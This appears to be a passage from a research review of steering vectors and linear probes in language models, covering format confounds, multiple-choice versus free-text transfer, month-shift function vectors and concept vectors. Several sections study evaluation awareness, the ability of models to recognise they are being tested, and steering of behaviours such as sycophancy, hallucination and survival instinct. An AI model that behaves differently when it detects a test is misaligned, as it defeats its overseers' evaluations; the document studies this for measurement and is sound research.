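Braun tried to improve the vectors by changing the prompts they came from, using 36 of the same datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat. Each of the seven prompt types used one or more of three elements, which were a filled-in answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well on average. They were also similarly unreliable, with 29 to 43 percent of test answers moving the wrong way, depending on the prompt type.

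Braun argues that the letter bias is one case of a broader problem, in which the differences from individual pairs point in different directions. The formula above shows how letters can cause this. If d is at right angles to b and twice as long, then b + d and b − d have a cosine similarity of −0.6, but d cancels when they are averaged, leaving exactly b.

Vectors made without a filled-in letter converged with fewer prompt pairs. With an instruction and no letter, the vector from ten pairs had a similarity above 0.95 to the vector from the full data for most behaviours, though repeating the same instruction in every prompt may also have made the pairs more alike. But these vectors steered no better, so noise from the letters is probably not the main reason steering is unreliable. Braun concludes that the model's representation of the behaviour matters more than the wording of the prompt.

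That conclusion may not hold outside multiple choice. Braun tested every vector on prompts that ended in "Answer: (" and acknowledged that this could favour vectors made from filled-in letters. Vectors made without letters might work better in free text, but this test couldn't measure that.

### From choosing an answer to writing one

Raj used contrastive activation addition to steer seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. For each behaviour and direction, Raj chose the steering strength that had the largest effect on multiple-choice answers while keeping losses on three general benchmarks within a set limit. On new multiple-choice questions, steering moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 12 percentage points in the intended direction, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

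Raj then tested three of the behaviours in free text, allowing benchmark losses of at most three percentage points. Each model answered 24 prompts per behaviour three times: steered away from the behaviour, not steered, and steered towards it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers from 0 to 4 without being told which condition each came from. In 12 of the 288 sets of three answers, the model never stopped writing in at least one condition, so Raj excluded those sets, leaving 276.

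| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

We can split each row into an effect that reverses with the sign of the vector and one that doesn't. The reversible effect is half the difference between the outer columns, which is 0.71 for sycophancy, 0.13 for refusal and about zero for hallucination. The other effect is the average of the outer columns minus the middle one, which is −0.23, −0.24 and +0.22 respectively. This split is approximate, because the strengths in the two directions could differ. The reversible effect is much larger than the other for sycophancy, but it is missing for hallucination, where a vector that represented a scale from accurate to invented should have produced one.

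Perhaps steering in either direction disturbed the models and led them to make more things up. The same settings lowered accuracy by an average of ten percentage points on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems that was not among the three protected benchmarks. A random vector of the same strength would be a good control in free text. If it also raised the hallucination score by about 0.2, the rise would not depend on the vector's content.

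The refusal numbers are less reliable than they look. All the removed sets came from Llama 3.1, including seven of its 24 refusal sets. Raj also did not check the judge against human ratings, so a small difference such as 2.51 versus 2.62 means little.

Raj also applied the hallucination vectors to two-option questions from TruthfulQA, which were not part of the vectors' original data, and they had the intended effect in seven of eight combinations of model and direction. The vectors therefore worked on new questions in the same format, but they seem to have transferred less well to free text.

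However, the behaviour may change along with the format. A sycophantic model agrees with the user's stated opinion whether it picks an option or writes a paragraph. To hallucinate in multiple choice, a model picks an invented answer over a true one when the prompt contains both, but in free text it has to invent the false answer itself, often because it doesn't know the true one. These could be different processes inside the model, so a vector for preferring false options might not affect how often the model invents things.

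### Making vectors from written responses

Researchers can avoid the answer letters by making vectors from free text. Hundia and colleagues had a model answer each prompt twice, once with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling it to show the behaviour and once with one telling it to do the opposite. A letter is a single token, but a response has many, so they compared three places to record the activations:

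- **Whole response:** the average over all the response's tokens, with the system prompt removed.
- **End of response:** the last token, also with the system prompt removed.
- **Before the response:** the last token of the prompt, with the system prompt still in place.

They tested five behaviours in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, using 128 pairs to make each vector and 32 prompts to test it. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the steered responses. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, averaged here over the three models, for the layer and strength that did best on separate validation prompts.

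| Behaviour | No steering | Whole response | End of response | Before the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Corrigibility | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Hallucination | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Survival instinct | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Sycophancy | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

So steering can greatly increase hallucination in free text, including in Llama 3.1 8B, which Raj also tested. The comparison isn't quite fair to the multiple-choice vectors. Hundia and colleagues required only that the text stay fluent, so they could steer harder than Raj, who also limited the loss of other abilities. They also steered only towards each behaviour, whereas Raj's clearest failure was that steering away from hallucination didn't reduce it. Applying both kinds of vector to the same prompts, in both directions and at matched strengths, would show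 how much the source of the vector matters.

Free-text vectors have format confounds of their own. Invented answers may be longer or more confident than honest ones, and a vector averaged over the response would include that difference. A vector recorded before the response may partly encode the system prompt's wording, or the fact that the model is about to follow an unusual instruction.

The same study suggests that a clear signal in multiple choice is a poor predictor of behaviour in free text. In multiple choice, Hundia and colleagues could tell from an activation's position along the steering direction whether the model's answer showed hallucination, with a score of at least 0.92 in all three models (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The score for sycophancy was at most 0.30, yet sycophancy was the behaviour that transferred to free text in Raj's test. The comparison is loose because only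 one model appears in both studies, but Hundia and colleagues also found that the method became inconsistent on free-text responses.

### Transfer can fail without answer letters

Vectors made from free text don't always transfer well to other free text, so answer letters aren't the whole problem. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing styles, such as rhetorical questions and emojis, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models answered short questions like "What makes a good cup of coffee?" with and without each style, and the researchers averaged the activations over the responses. They then applied the vectors while the models wrote summaries and emails.

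The strength of many styles changed. Writing in the second person and organising text under headings transferred poorly in both models, while the style of a tweet became stronger. More styles weakened in summaries than in emails, and Subbiah and colleagues suggest that a personal style is less natural in a summary.

Some of the drop may come from the measurements. The researchers tuned each vector's layer and strength on the short questions, which would make it look better there. They also used different judges and scales for the two settings. Still, neither setting had answer letters, so letters can't explain the changes.

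Some settings may respond less to steering than others. That would explain why, in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, a vector's effect depended more on the setting it was applied to than on the setting it came from. The researchers gave models questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor, and steered them to mention the cue in their reasoning. In Gemma 3 12B, steering raised the share of responses that mentioned the professor by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on a set of reasoning tasks and 6 on graduate-level science questions. A vector made on one of these datasets worked about as well on another as that dataset's own vector did.

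Qwen3.5 9B gave a more surprising result. Vectors made on MMLU and on the reasoning tasks had almost no effect on those tasks, but they increased mentions of the professor on the science questions. They must have contained something useful that testing them only on their original tasks would have missed.

The earlier correlations of 0.87 and 0.97 between transfer and the target's own response to steering make these findings look more secure than they are. Steering reliably increased mentions of the cue in only one of three models. Part of each correlation came from making both measurements on the same test questions. When the researchers used separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 across cues and 0.75 across datasets, though the smaller samples account for much of the drop. They also chose a different layer for each setting, so some of the differences between settings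 may be due to the choice of layer.

### Why did the transfer fail?

A steering vector that works in multiple choice may fail in free text for at least three reasons. It may encode something specific to the multiple-choice format, such as an answer letter or the act of picking an option. The two settings may test different behaviours under the same name. Or free text may be hard to steer with any vector.

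Two tests would help to separate these. One is to make a new vector from free text and see whether it works in free text. The other is to keep the questions and both options but have the model write out its chosen answer without a letter, which changes the format while leaving the behaviour almost the same.

| Reason for the failure | New vector in free text | Old vector when the model writes out its choice |
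|---|---|---|
| Format in the vector | Works | Fails |
| Different behaviour | Works | Works |
| Free text resists steering | Fails | Could do either |

The second test would detect a vector that depends on letters, but not one that depends on having options to choose from. To detect dependence on options, researchers would have to test every behaviour in every format, including one without options.

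For hallucination, the results from Hundia and colleagues make it unlikely that free text resists steering in general, at least when steering towards the behaviour. The remaining explanations are a vector tied to the format and a difference in the behaviour, and Raj's data can't distinguish between them. For refusal, Raj cites work by Arditi and colleagues in which changing a single direction changed how often models refused, so free text doesn't seem to resist that kind of steering in general either.

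One failed vector isn't enough to show that a setting resists steering. In Qwen3.5 9B, vectors averaged over whole responses raised the survival-instinct score only from 0.39 to 0.45, but vectors recorded before the response raised it from 0.41 to 0.99.

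## How can an experiment separate format from content?

A crossed design avoids format confounds by including every combination of format and content. Two formats and two kinds of content make four groups of prompts, or a 2×2 design. Several research teams have found signs in models' activations of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. But their test prompts also looked different from ordinary requests, so the activations may reflect that difference in format instead.

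### Probes and steering vectors share a confound

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built linear probes for Llama 3.3 70B. They built their main probe with the same method as contrastive activation addition, using yes-or-no questions about whether the model knew it was being evaluated. They scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along the probe's direction.

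The probe separated test questions from real users' requests with an AUROC of 0.816. AUROC is the probability that a random test question scores higher than a random user request, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prompt length alone reached 0.584.

The same direction u can serve as a probe or as a steering vector. The probe scores an activation h by the dot product h · u, while steering adds αu to h.

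Suppose u is the sum of a part c for "this is a test" and a part f for "this looks like a benchmark". The score is then h · c + h · f, so a benchmark-like layout raises it even when nobody is testing the model. Steering with u adds αf along with αc. Probes that use a direction fitted by a classifier, rather than a difference between averages, can pick up format in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues noticed a hint of this problem in maths questions from real users, which could score as tests if they resembled benchmark problems.

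### Four groups of prompts

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) combined each context (evaluation or ordinary use) with each format (benchmark or conversational), giving four groups of prompts. The standard probe was trained on only two groups, benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests, so format and context always went together. Another probe was trained on all four. The table shows how often each probe labelled a prompt "evaluation", using activations from layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

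| Format and context | Source of the prompts | Standard probe | Four-group probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, evaluation | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational, evaluation | First turns from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Conversational, ordinary use | ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Benchmark, ordinary use | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark items | 94.5% | 7.2% |

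The standard probe followed the format in all four groups. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova chose chat requests that matched the benchmark questions in length. A formal tone doesn't explain it either. When the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the requests in academic language but kept them free-form, the probe labelled almost none of them "evaluation".

DeepSeek-V3 introduced one error in the rewriting by sometimes filling in answers to the multiple-choice questions it wrote. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the standard probe labelled only 55 to 70 percent of the questions "evaluation".

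If context changes the activations by C and format changes them by F, subtracting ordinary chat from benchmark tests gives C + F. With all four combinations of context and format, a researcher can subtract the average of the two ordinary-use groups from the average of the two evaluation groups. Each average contains both formats equally, so F cancels and leaves C, much as balancing the answer letters removes them from a multiple-choice vector. The researcher can also compute C separately within each format and check whether the two results point the same way. Devbunova trained classifiers as probes instead of subtracting averages, but with all four groups in the training data, format alone no longer predicted the label.

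### What did the four-group probe learn?

Devbunova concludes that the four-group probe learned the context, but it may have learned to recognise the datasets instead. Both ordinary-use groups come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation group does, so a probe that recognised ShareGPT's usual topics would get nearly every prompt right. Prompt length could also help the probe, because the MuTual prompts are shorter than the others.

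Some of the labels are also debatable. The first turn of a dialogue, without the question that followed it, gives little sign that it comes from a test. So the standard probe, which labeled none of these prompts "evaluation", was not clearly wrong, and the four-group probe's perfect score on them is a little suspicious. A user's request with four answer options added has arguably become a test question, but its label is based on where the request came from, which isn't in the model's input.

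Devbunova tested the four-group probe on a random fifth of the prompts, so the training data included prompts from every group. This is a weak test of whether the probe found a general direction for context. When activations have thousands of dimensions, a linear classifier can usually separate four distinct clusters into any two pairs, even if the pairing is arbitrary.

The four groups can be paired in three ways: by context, by format, or diagonally, with benchmark tests and ordinary chat in one pair and the remaining two groups in the other. The diagonal pairing corresponds to no obvious concept. If a probe learned it as well as it learned context, the high accuracy for context would be weak evidence that the model represents context.

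*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) uses a stricter measure from neuroscience called cross-condition generalisation. A classifier learns a distinction under some conditions and is then tested under conditions it has never seen. Zeng and Wang applied this measure to Llama and Qwen models in a task where the correct responses to four nonsense words reversed from time to time without warning. They measured ordinary decoding accuracy separately, because a classifier can distinguish groups of activations without finding a direction that works in new conditions.

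Researchers could train a classifier on Devbunova's benchmark-format prompts to distinguish evaluation from ordinary use, then test it on the conversational prompts. The classifier could still rely on ShareGPT's topics, since they appear in both formats. Using the same questions in all four groups would prevent that.

### The wording of the frame

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six framings that announced an evaluation and six that suggested ordinary use, then put the same tasks inside each. Each pairing of an evaluation framing with an ordinary-use framing gives a mean-difference direction, so there were 36 directions for each of ten models.

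Two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. Some of those pairs share a framing, and for pairs that share none, Noël's breakdown of the variance implies a similarity of about 0.27. So the directions have something in common, but most of each direction depends on the wording of its framings.

The wording can even reverse a conclusion. On four sizes of Qwen 2.5, the probe's score rose with model size for 21 of the pairs and fell for 15. An experiment therefore needs more than one wording for each side of the contrast, even when the tasks are identical.

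In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) also matched the tasks, making a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. Steering with it made models more likely to mention being evaluated, by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3 in Qwen3-8B. But a vector for the topic of evaluation could have the same effect without making the model believe anything about its situation. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts they used to test the direction as a probe also differed in topic, style and length.

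### Does the signal survive rewriting?

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that models have a representation of evaluation that persists when the format changes. They trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B Instruct using questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), then tested it on rewritten versions of held-out questions. The rewrites reduced the model's own accuracy at recognising tests from 57.5 percent to as little as 33.8 percent, but the probe's AUROC stayed above 0.98.

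These rewrites were mild, however. One added instructions about the output format after the question, and the others added a statement before it that the assistant was being tested. All of them kept the original question, including any words that revealed whether it was a test. Noël found that a classifier using only word counts could separate the two classes in this dataset with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choices" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated a real request. A probe could therefore score 0.98 without representing evaluation.

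In a harder test, Nayan and colleagues made probes from separate questions about evaluation and applied them to Devbunova's prompts in ten Gemma models. Probes at each model's best layer had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.75, but the average over all layers was about 0.51. The best layer varied by model, from the 2nd to the 47th.

Choosing the best of many layers can produce scores like these by chance. On the SAD questions, Noël used randomly assigned labels to make directions for Qwen 2.5 7B. At their best layers, these directions typically had AUROCs of about 0.3 or 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. The comparison is rough because the data and models differ, but it suggests that the remaining signal in Devbunova's prompts could be small or absent.

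The direction can still affect behaviour. Nayan and colleagues added it at three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which raised or lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. Random vectors had no such effect. This control rules out general disturbance as the cause, but it doesn't show that the vector encodes evaluation. A vector for benchmark format, made from ordinary requests with and without the benchmark layout, would be a better comparison.

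### Do larger models rely less on format?

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models whether prompts came from a test and had them explain their answers. They then used Llama 3.3 70B to sort the explanations by their main reason. Reasons the paper calls structural fell from over 90 percent in models with fewer than 5 billion parameters to about 60 percent in models near 12 billion. The larger models more often recognised a known benchmark or reasoned about the purpose of the prompt.

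But the structural category combines two reasons, the format of the task, such as multiple-choice options, and artificial-looking input, such as invented names, which is closer to content. The share of explanations that mainly cited artificial input was about 22 percentage points lower on average in the two largest models than in the three smallest, while the share that mainly cited task format was only about 8 points lower. Format was still the main reason in 28 to 34 percent of the larger models' explanations.

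These figures describe what models write, which may not match how they reach their answers. The instructions also asked for "structural or semantic evidence", which may have encouraged models to mention structure. Testing whether format matters less inside the larger models would require probes or steering.

### A procedure for relational vectors

The same principles apply to a vector for a relation such as "opposite of". A careful experiment could follow these steps.

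1. **Cross every relation with every format.** Use the same input words and the same number of worked examples wherever possible, and write several versions of each format.
2. **Balance the answers.** Make each option position correct equally often for every relation. Use the same words as answers to different relations, so that "weak" is sometimes the antonym of "strong" and sometimes the synonym of "feeble". End all the prompts with the same token, because the vectors come from the activations there.
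3. **Set one format aside.** Keep some input words for the final test as well.
4. **Centre the heads' outputs by format** in each of the remaining formats.
5. **Choose the heads, layer and strength** using only these formats.
6. **Test on the held-out format.** With the settings fixed, make a vector from the held-out format and add it to prompts in the other formats. Then take vectors from the other formats and add them to held-out prompts.
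7. **Compare each result with two controls:** no steering, and a vector of the same length for the wrong relation.

Opiełka and colleagues crossed relations with formats in this way, but they held no format out when choosing the heads.

### Applying the procedure to antonyms

Suppose the experiment has three relations and four formats, with multiple choice held out. The table shows one input word in all twelve cells.

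| Format | Antonym | Synonym | Related noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in English | strong → weak | strong → powerful | strong → strength |
| Examples in French | fort → faible | fort → puissant | fort → force |
| English instruction | Give the opposite: strong → weak | Give a synonym: strong → powerful | Give the noun: strong → strength |
| Multiple choice in English (held out) | Letter for "weak" | Letter for "powerful" | Letter for "strength" |

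Every multiple-choice question about "strong" would list "weak", "powerful", "strength" and an unrelated word, in random order. The model then couldn't find the antonym by picking the only related word. The worked examples could also use the same words and options for every relation, so that only the correct letters change. Antonym and synonym prompts would then have almost the same text, so a consistent difference between their vectors would be hard to attribute to layout or vocabulary.

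For the final test, the researchers would make an antonym vector from the other three formats and add it to multiple-choice questions. As in AmbiguousICL, the worked examples would illustrate two relations, here antonyms and synonyms in equal numbers. The next table gives made-up probabilities for two possible outcomes, one where the vectors carry the relation and one where they only make the model more likely to choose a related word.

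| Vector added | Carries the relation: "weak" | Carries the relation: "powerful" | Related word only: "weak" | Related word only: "powerful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Antonym | 60% | 15% | 40% | 40% |
| Synonym | 15% | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Without the wrong-relation vector, the rise from 30 to 40 percent in the second outcome would look like a modest success for the antonym vector. If the antonym vector left "weak" at 30 percent and the synonym vector lowered it to 15, then without the unsteered baseline the antonym vector would look twice as good as the synonym vector despite having no effect.

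Subtracting the format average causes a problem when there are only three relations. The antonym vector becomes two-thirds of the original minus a third of each of the other two vectors, so it may work partly by suppressing synonyms. Adding more relations would reduce this effect. The researchers could also test the vector against a relation left out of the average, such as "strong → stronger".

The antonym vector might also fail because multiple-choice prompts are hard to steer, as some settings were in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. The researchers could check this by testing whether a vector tuned on separate multiple-choice prompts does better.

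Finally, the researchers should repeat the procedure with each format held out in turn, since one success could depend on a lucky choice of format. They also need enough wordings within each format. Noël estimated that comparing models reliably would take about nine pairs of framings, even on the generous assumption that models differ as much as published scores suggest. Adding test questions to a single pair hardly helped. Relational vectors may need a different number, but a few dozen prompts in each of several templates would probably be more informative than hundreds in one.

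## Can a vector pass the standard checks and still encode the wrong relation?

An August 2026 experiment on Llama 3.2 3B produced function vectors that passed the standard checks but encoded the wrong relation. They were meant to encode "move k months forward", which takes March to August when k is 5. When the extraction prompts used only a few different months, the vectors were stable and tripled the model's accuracy on prompts with no examples. But for most values of k, they made the model name a month next to the one in the query. Every prompt had the same format, so crossing relations with formats would not have exposed the mistake.

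### Vectors from part of the year

Language models represent the months as points on a circle in their activations. The researchers checked whether the vectors for the twelve shifts also form a circle and found that they do not. As a control, they made vectors from prompts whose example inputs came from only part of the year. For a shift of five months (k = 5), the September–December prompts have four possible pairs: September → February, October → March, November → April and December → May. These prompts had as many examples as the original ones, so they repeated some pairs.

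The researchers made the vectors with the method of Todd and colleagues, then checked whether the model could do the task from the examples, whether vectors from separate halves of the prompts agreed, and whether adding a vector helped when the prompt had no examples. Every set of months passed all three checks. Vectors from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.98 for the full year and slightly over 0.99 for the restricted sets. Adding even the vectors that later proved worst raised accuracy without examples from 0.08 to 0.26.

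### Scoring the vector against a rival

The researchers then read the steered outputs and noticed how many were neighbouring months. They measured this with a margin:

margin = share of outputs that give the intended month − share that give either neighbouring month

A vector that always produces the intended shift scores +1, and one that always produces a neighbouring month scores −1. The average covers k from 2 to 10. It excludes k = 1 and k = 11, where the intended month is itself a neighbour, and also k = 0.

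If the intended relation is "k months forward" and k = 5, the intended answer for "February" is July, and the rival answers are the neighbouring months, January and March. In a made-up example, the model gives the intended month for one of the twelve query months, a neighbour for ten and the query month itself for one. The margin is the share of intended answers minus the share of neighbours, or 1/12 − 10/12 = −0.75. With k = 1, the intended answer for February is March, which is also a neighbour, so we can't tell from a correct output whether the vector encodes "one month forward" or "a neighbouring month".

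| Months used as example inputs | Distinct months per prompt | Accuracy with examples, worst shift | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| 9 months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

The model was more accurate with fewer distinct months, so choosing extraction prompts by its accuracy would have favored the sets that gave bad vectors. Even the best vectors were mediocre, since a margin of +0.35 means that at most 68 percent of the outputs were right.

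The bad vectors had not simply memorised their example pairs. When the test covered only September to December, every output from the vectors built on those four months was a neighbour. None of the 672 tested combinations of vector, layer and strength gave the bad vectors a positive margin.

### Why accuracy tripled anyway

Without a vector or examples, the model repeats the query month, which is correct only for k = 0, so its average accuracy is 1/12, or 0.08. With the September–December vectors, a margin of −0.94 means that at most 3 percent of answers can be correct for k from 2 to 10. Nearly all of the 0.26 average accuracy must therefore come from k = 0, 1 and 11.

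| Shift | No vector | September–December vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right | Nearly always right |
| 1 | Wrong | Nearly always right |
| 2 to 10 | Wrong | Nearly always wrong |
| 11 | Wrong | Nearly always right |
| Average accuracy | 1/12 = 0.08 | About 3/12 = 0.25 |

So almost the whole gain comes from two shifts where the right answer is a neighbouring month. Averaging over all twelve shifts hides this, but reporting accuracy for each shift would have shown it.

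By the same arithmetic, the researchers' description of the vectors as completely ignoring k needs qualifying. If all twelve vectors had produced an even mix of the two neighbours, the vectors for k = 1 and k = 11 would each have been right half the time and the one for k = 0 never, and average accuracy would still have been 0.08. The vectors must have differed at least for those three shifts. Across the September–December outputs, the month before and the month after were about equally common, but that could also happen if small shifts gave the next month and large shifts the previous one, in which case the vectors would have preserved the direction around the calendar but not the distance.

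The stability check was also weak, because the researchers found that a component common to all the shifts made up 80 to 95 percent of the vectors. If that is a share of squared length, vectors for two different shifts would already have a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to 0.95. A similarity of 0.99 between halves would then mostly confirm that the common part is stable. Subtracting the average over the twelve shifts before comparing the halves would test whether the part that depends on k is stable too.

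### Is a lack of variety to blame?

The researchers suggest that the failure occurs because three distinct example inputs leave the task underdetermined, so the vector encodes a familiar relation, "next" or "previous", instead. But the example September → February rules out both. The model also used the same prompts to give correct answers for months that were not among the examples. It had therefore inferred the shift, but the vector failed to capture it.

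The way the model does the calculation may be part of the explanation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding six and eight, then converting 14 to February. If the smaller model does something similar, it needs the number k, and the selected heads may have carried only the instruction to answer with a month. Heads can carry an "add k" rule in a related task. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) traced Llama 3 8B's ability to infer that rule from examples to three heads. The study used optimisation to find them, and this method might also find heads that the month experiment missed.

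The sets differed in more than variety. The four that failed are all runs of consecutive months, so their example inputs are neighbours, which might itself make "neighbouring month" more prominent. Prompts built from January, April, July and October would help separate the two effects, because they would have little variety but no neighbours. The low-variety prompts also repeat their examples more often. Variety also can't explain why January–April scored −0.70 and September–December −0.94, since prompts from both sets averaged 3.0 distinct months.

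It is also unclear how common the problem is. The result comes from one model and one family of tasks, and a second family did not meet the researchers' requirements. The researchers could test only one extraction method, because Hendel and colleagues' method failed to produce the middle shifts even with all twelve months. Months are also an unusually small vocabulary, whereas prompts for antonyms or plurals can easily use different words in every example.

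### Vectors for relations and vectors for single concepts

A relation can also have a direction, as in lower case to upper case. A vector for such a relation should make the output depend on the input, turning "a" into "A" and "b" into "B". A vector for a single concept, such as "cold", makes the model write about cold things whatever the prompt contains, whereas an antonym vector makes it produce "cold" only when the input is something like "hot".

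Vectors made from worked examples can preserve a relation's direction. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* tested this by overwriting activations in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. It compared vectors for each direction with vectors from prompts that mixed the two, where the model had to turn "a" into "A" but "B" into "b".

| Task | Forward | Reverse | Mixed | Mixed, with examples and no vector |
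|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Singular to plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| English to French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Antonym | – | – | 0.73 | 0.83 |

On the mixed letter task, the vectors produced the correct letter but not the correct case. So one vector can encode either direction, but usually not a rule for choosing between them.

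The paper's explanation is that a task vector acts like a single worked example. In a simplified transformer, this restricts the mapping to a rank-one matrix, W = uvᵀ, which turns every input into a multiple of u. If W turns x into y and y back into x, both must be multiples of u. Since applying W twice returns x, y must be either x or −x. The paper matches these two cases to copying, where the vector scored 0.98, and to antonyms. The match with antonyms is loose, because "hot" and "cold" have too much in common for one to be the negative of the other. "Opposite" may just be a familiar relation that works both ways, while "swap the case" is rare in ordinary text.

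### Does a concept's vector show what includes it?

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* looked for one-way relations in vectors for single mathematical concepts. Every field is a ring, but not every ring is a field, so text about fields should count as text about rings more than text about rings counts as text about fields.

The study made its centred vectors from the last tokens of short texts. It then scored texts about one concept along another concept's vector and divided the result by the score of that other concept's own texts. Suppose the vector for "ring" is (2, 0) and the one for "field" is (2, 1). Their dot product is 4, so field texts score 4/4 on "ring" and ring texts score 4/5 on "field". The field texts' score is higher, which is the right direction for the difference.

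The real vectors showed no such pattern. In 520 pairs of a general concept and a special case, the score was higher in the expected direction 54 to 59 percent of the time across four models, and every confidence interval included 50 percent. Texts about a special case also scored no higher on the general concept than on unrelated concepts at the same distance in the network of definitions. Scores did fall with distance, in one model from 0.42 at three steps to 0.26 at five, but simple word statistics from the same texts reproduced this decline, and it disappeared when the study controlled for them.

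This was a narrow test of direction, because a dot product is the same in either order. When the dot product is positive, the comparison depends only on whether the general concept has the shorter vector. There was little reason to expect a model to store inclusion in the lengths of these vectors.

The models did represent a closely related asymmetry. The study trained a linear probe on statements such as "the integers are a ring" and tested whether it could separate true statements from near misses for structures left out of training. In a near miss, the object belongs to a more general structure but not to the one named. The probe's AUROC was about 0.85 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.20 for the same probe on word counts. But the probe may have learned to recognise true statements in general rather than membership specifically.

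The vectors for single concepts seem to track what a text is about. In an abelian group, the order in which two elements are combined doesn't matter. The integers under addition are abelian, while S₃, the group of rearrangements of three objects, is a standard non-abelian example. Yet texts about S₃ scored higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers, presumably because they discuss the property that S₃ lacks.

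The study also computed a different mean-difference vector from questions of the form "Is x a ring?". It recorded the activation at the object's name and subtracted the average for non-members from the average for members. On objects left out of the averages, this gave an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89 in the larger model, compared with 0.44 to 0.52 for the original vectors. The model had the information, but the original choice of texts, position and baseline had removed it from the vectors.

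### Can two concept vectors make a relation vector?

Subtracting one concept's vector from another's could recover the relation between them. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* speculates that subtracting "Greece" from "Athens", in the part of the activations that carries word meaning, may give the function vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw".

The mathematical vectors offer little support for the idea that a relation is a fixed direction. If "quotient of" were one, the difference between the vectors for "group" and "quotient group" should be similar to the same difference for other structures. Differences for the same relation had an average cosine similarity of only 0.06, compared with 0.02 for different relations. Noise could explain some of the low similarity, because vectors from two halves of a concept's texts had a reliability of only about 0.70, and subtracting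 two related vectors removes much of their common signal. The study also used whole activations, not a subspace chosen for word meaning.

In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) looked for relations in the arrangement of many such steps. They made mean-difference vectors for 18 water words, such as "frost" and "boiling water", and for temperatures in degrees. They subtracted vectors within each domain to get 49 steps from colder to warmer. For example, the step from icy to boiling water corresponds to the step from 1 to 100 °C.

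They used RSA to check whether the similarities among the steps had the same ranking in both domains, which doesn't require corresponding steps to point the same way. In Gemma 2 2B, the rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.62. Randomly reassigning the temperatures gave 0.31 on average and exceeded 0.41 only 5 percent of the time. The average is above zero because two steps that share an endpoint are similar under any assignment. Corresponding steps had an average cosine similarity of only 0.07, so comparing them directly would have found almost no similarity.

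Three metaphors gave similar results, although the vectors came from texts that used every word literally. The arrangement of size words matched that of importance words, and the arrangement of war words matched that of argument words, at all four layers tested in Gemma and in two 32-billion-parameter models. The match between food and ideas was fragile. At one layer in Gemma, it was no longer statistically significant when Cowley and colleagues removed the single pair that had failed to steer. Only two of ten pairs of professions, such as medicine and law, matched better than chance.

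Random reassignment shows that the match isn't an accident, but it doesn't show that the match is about temperature. Water words and Celsius readings both run from low to high, so the same numbers in kilograms might fit the water words just as well. The method could also miss the direction of the scale. An evenly spaced series has the same pattern of steps when reversed, so matching "boiling water" with the lowest temperature could score nearly as high as the correct pairing. Cowley and colleagues also note that they did not test whether models use these arrangements.

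### Choosing a rival and items that separate it

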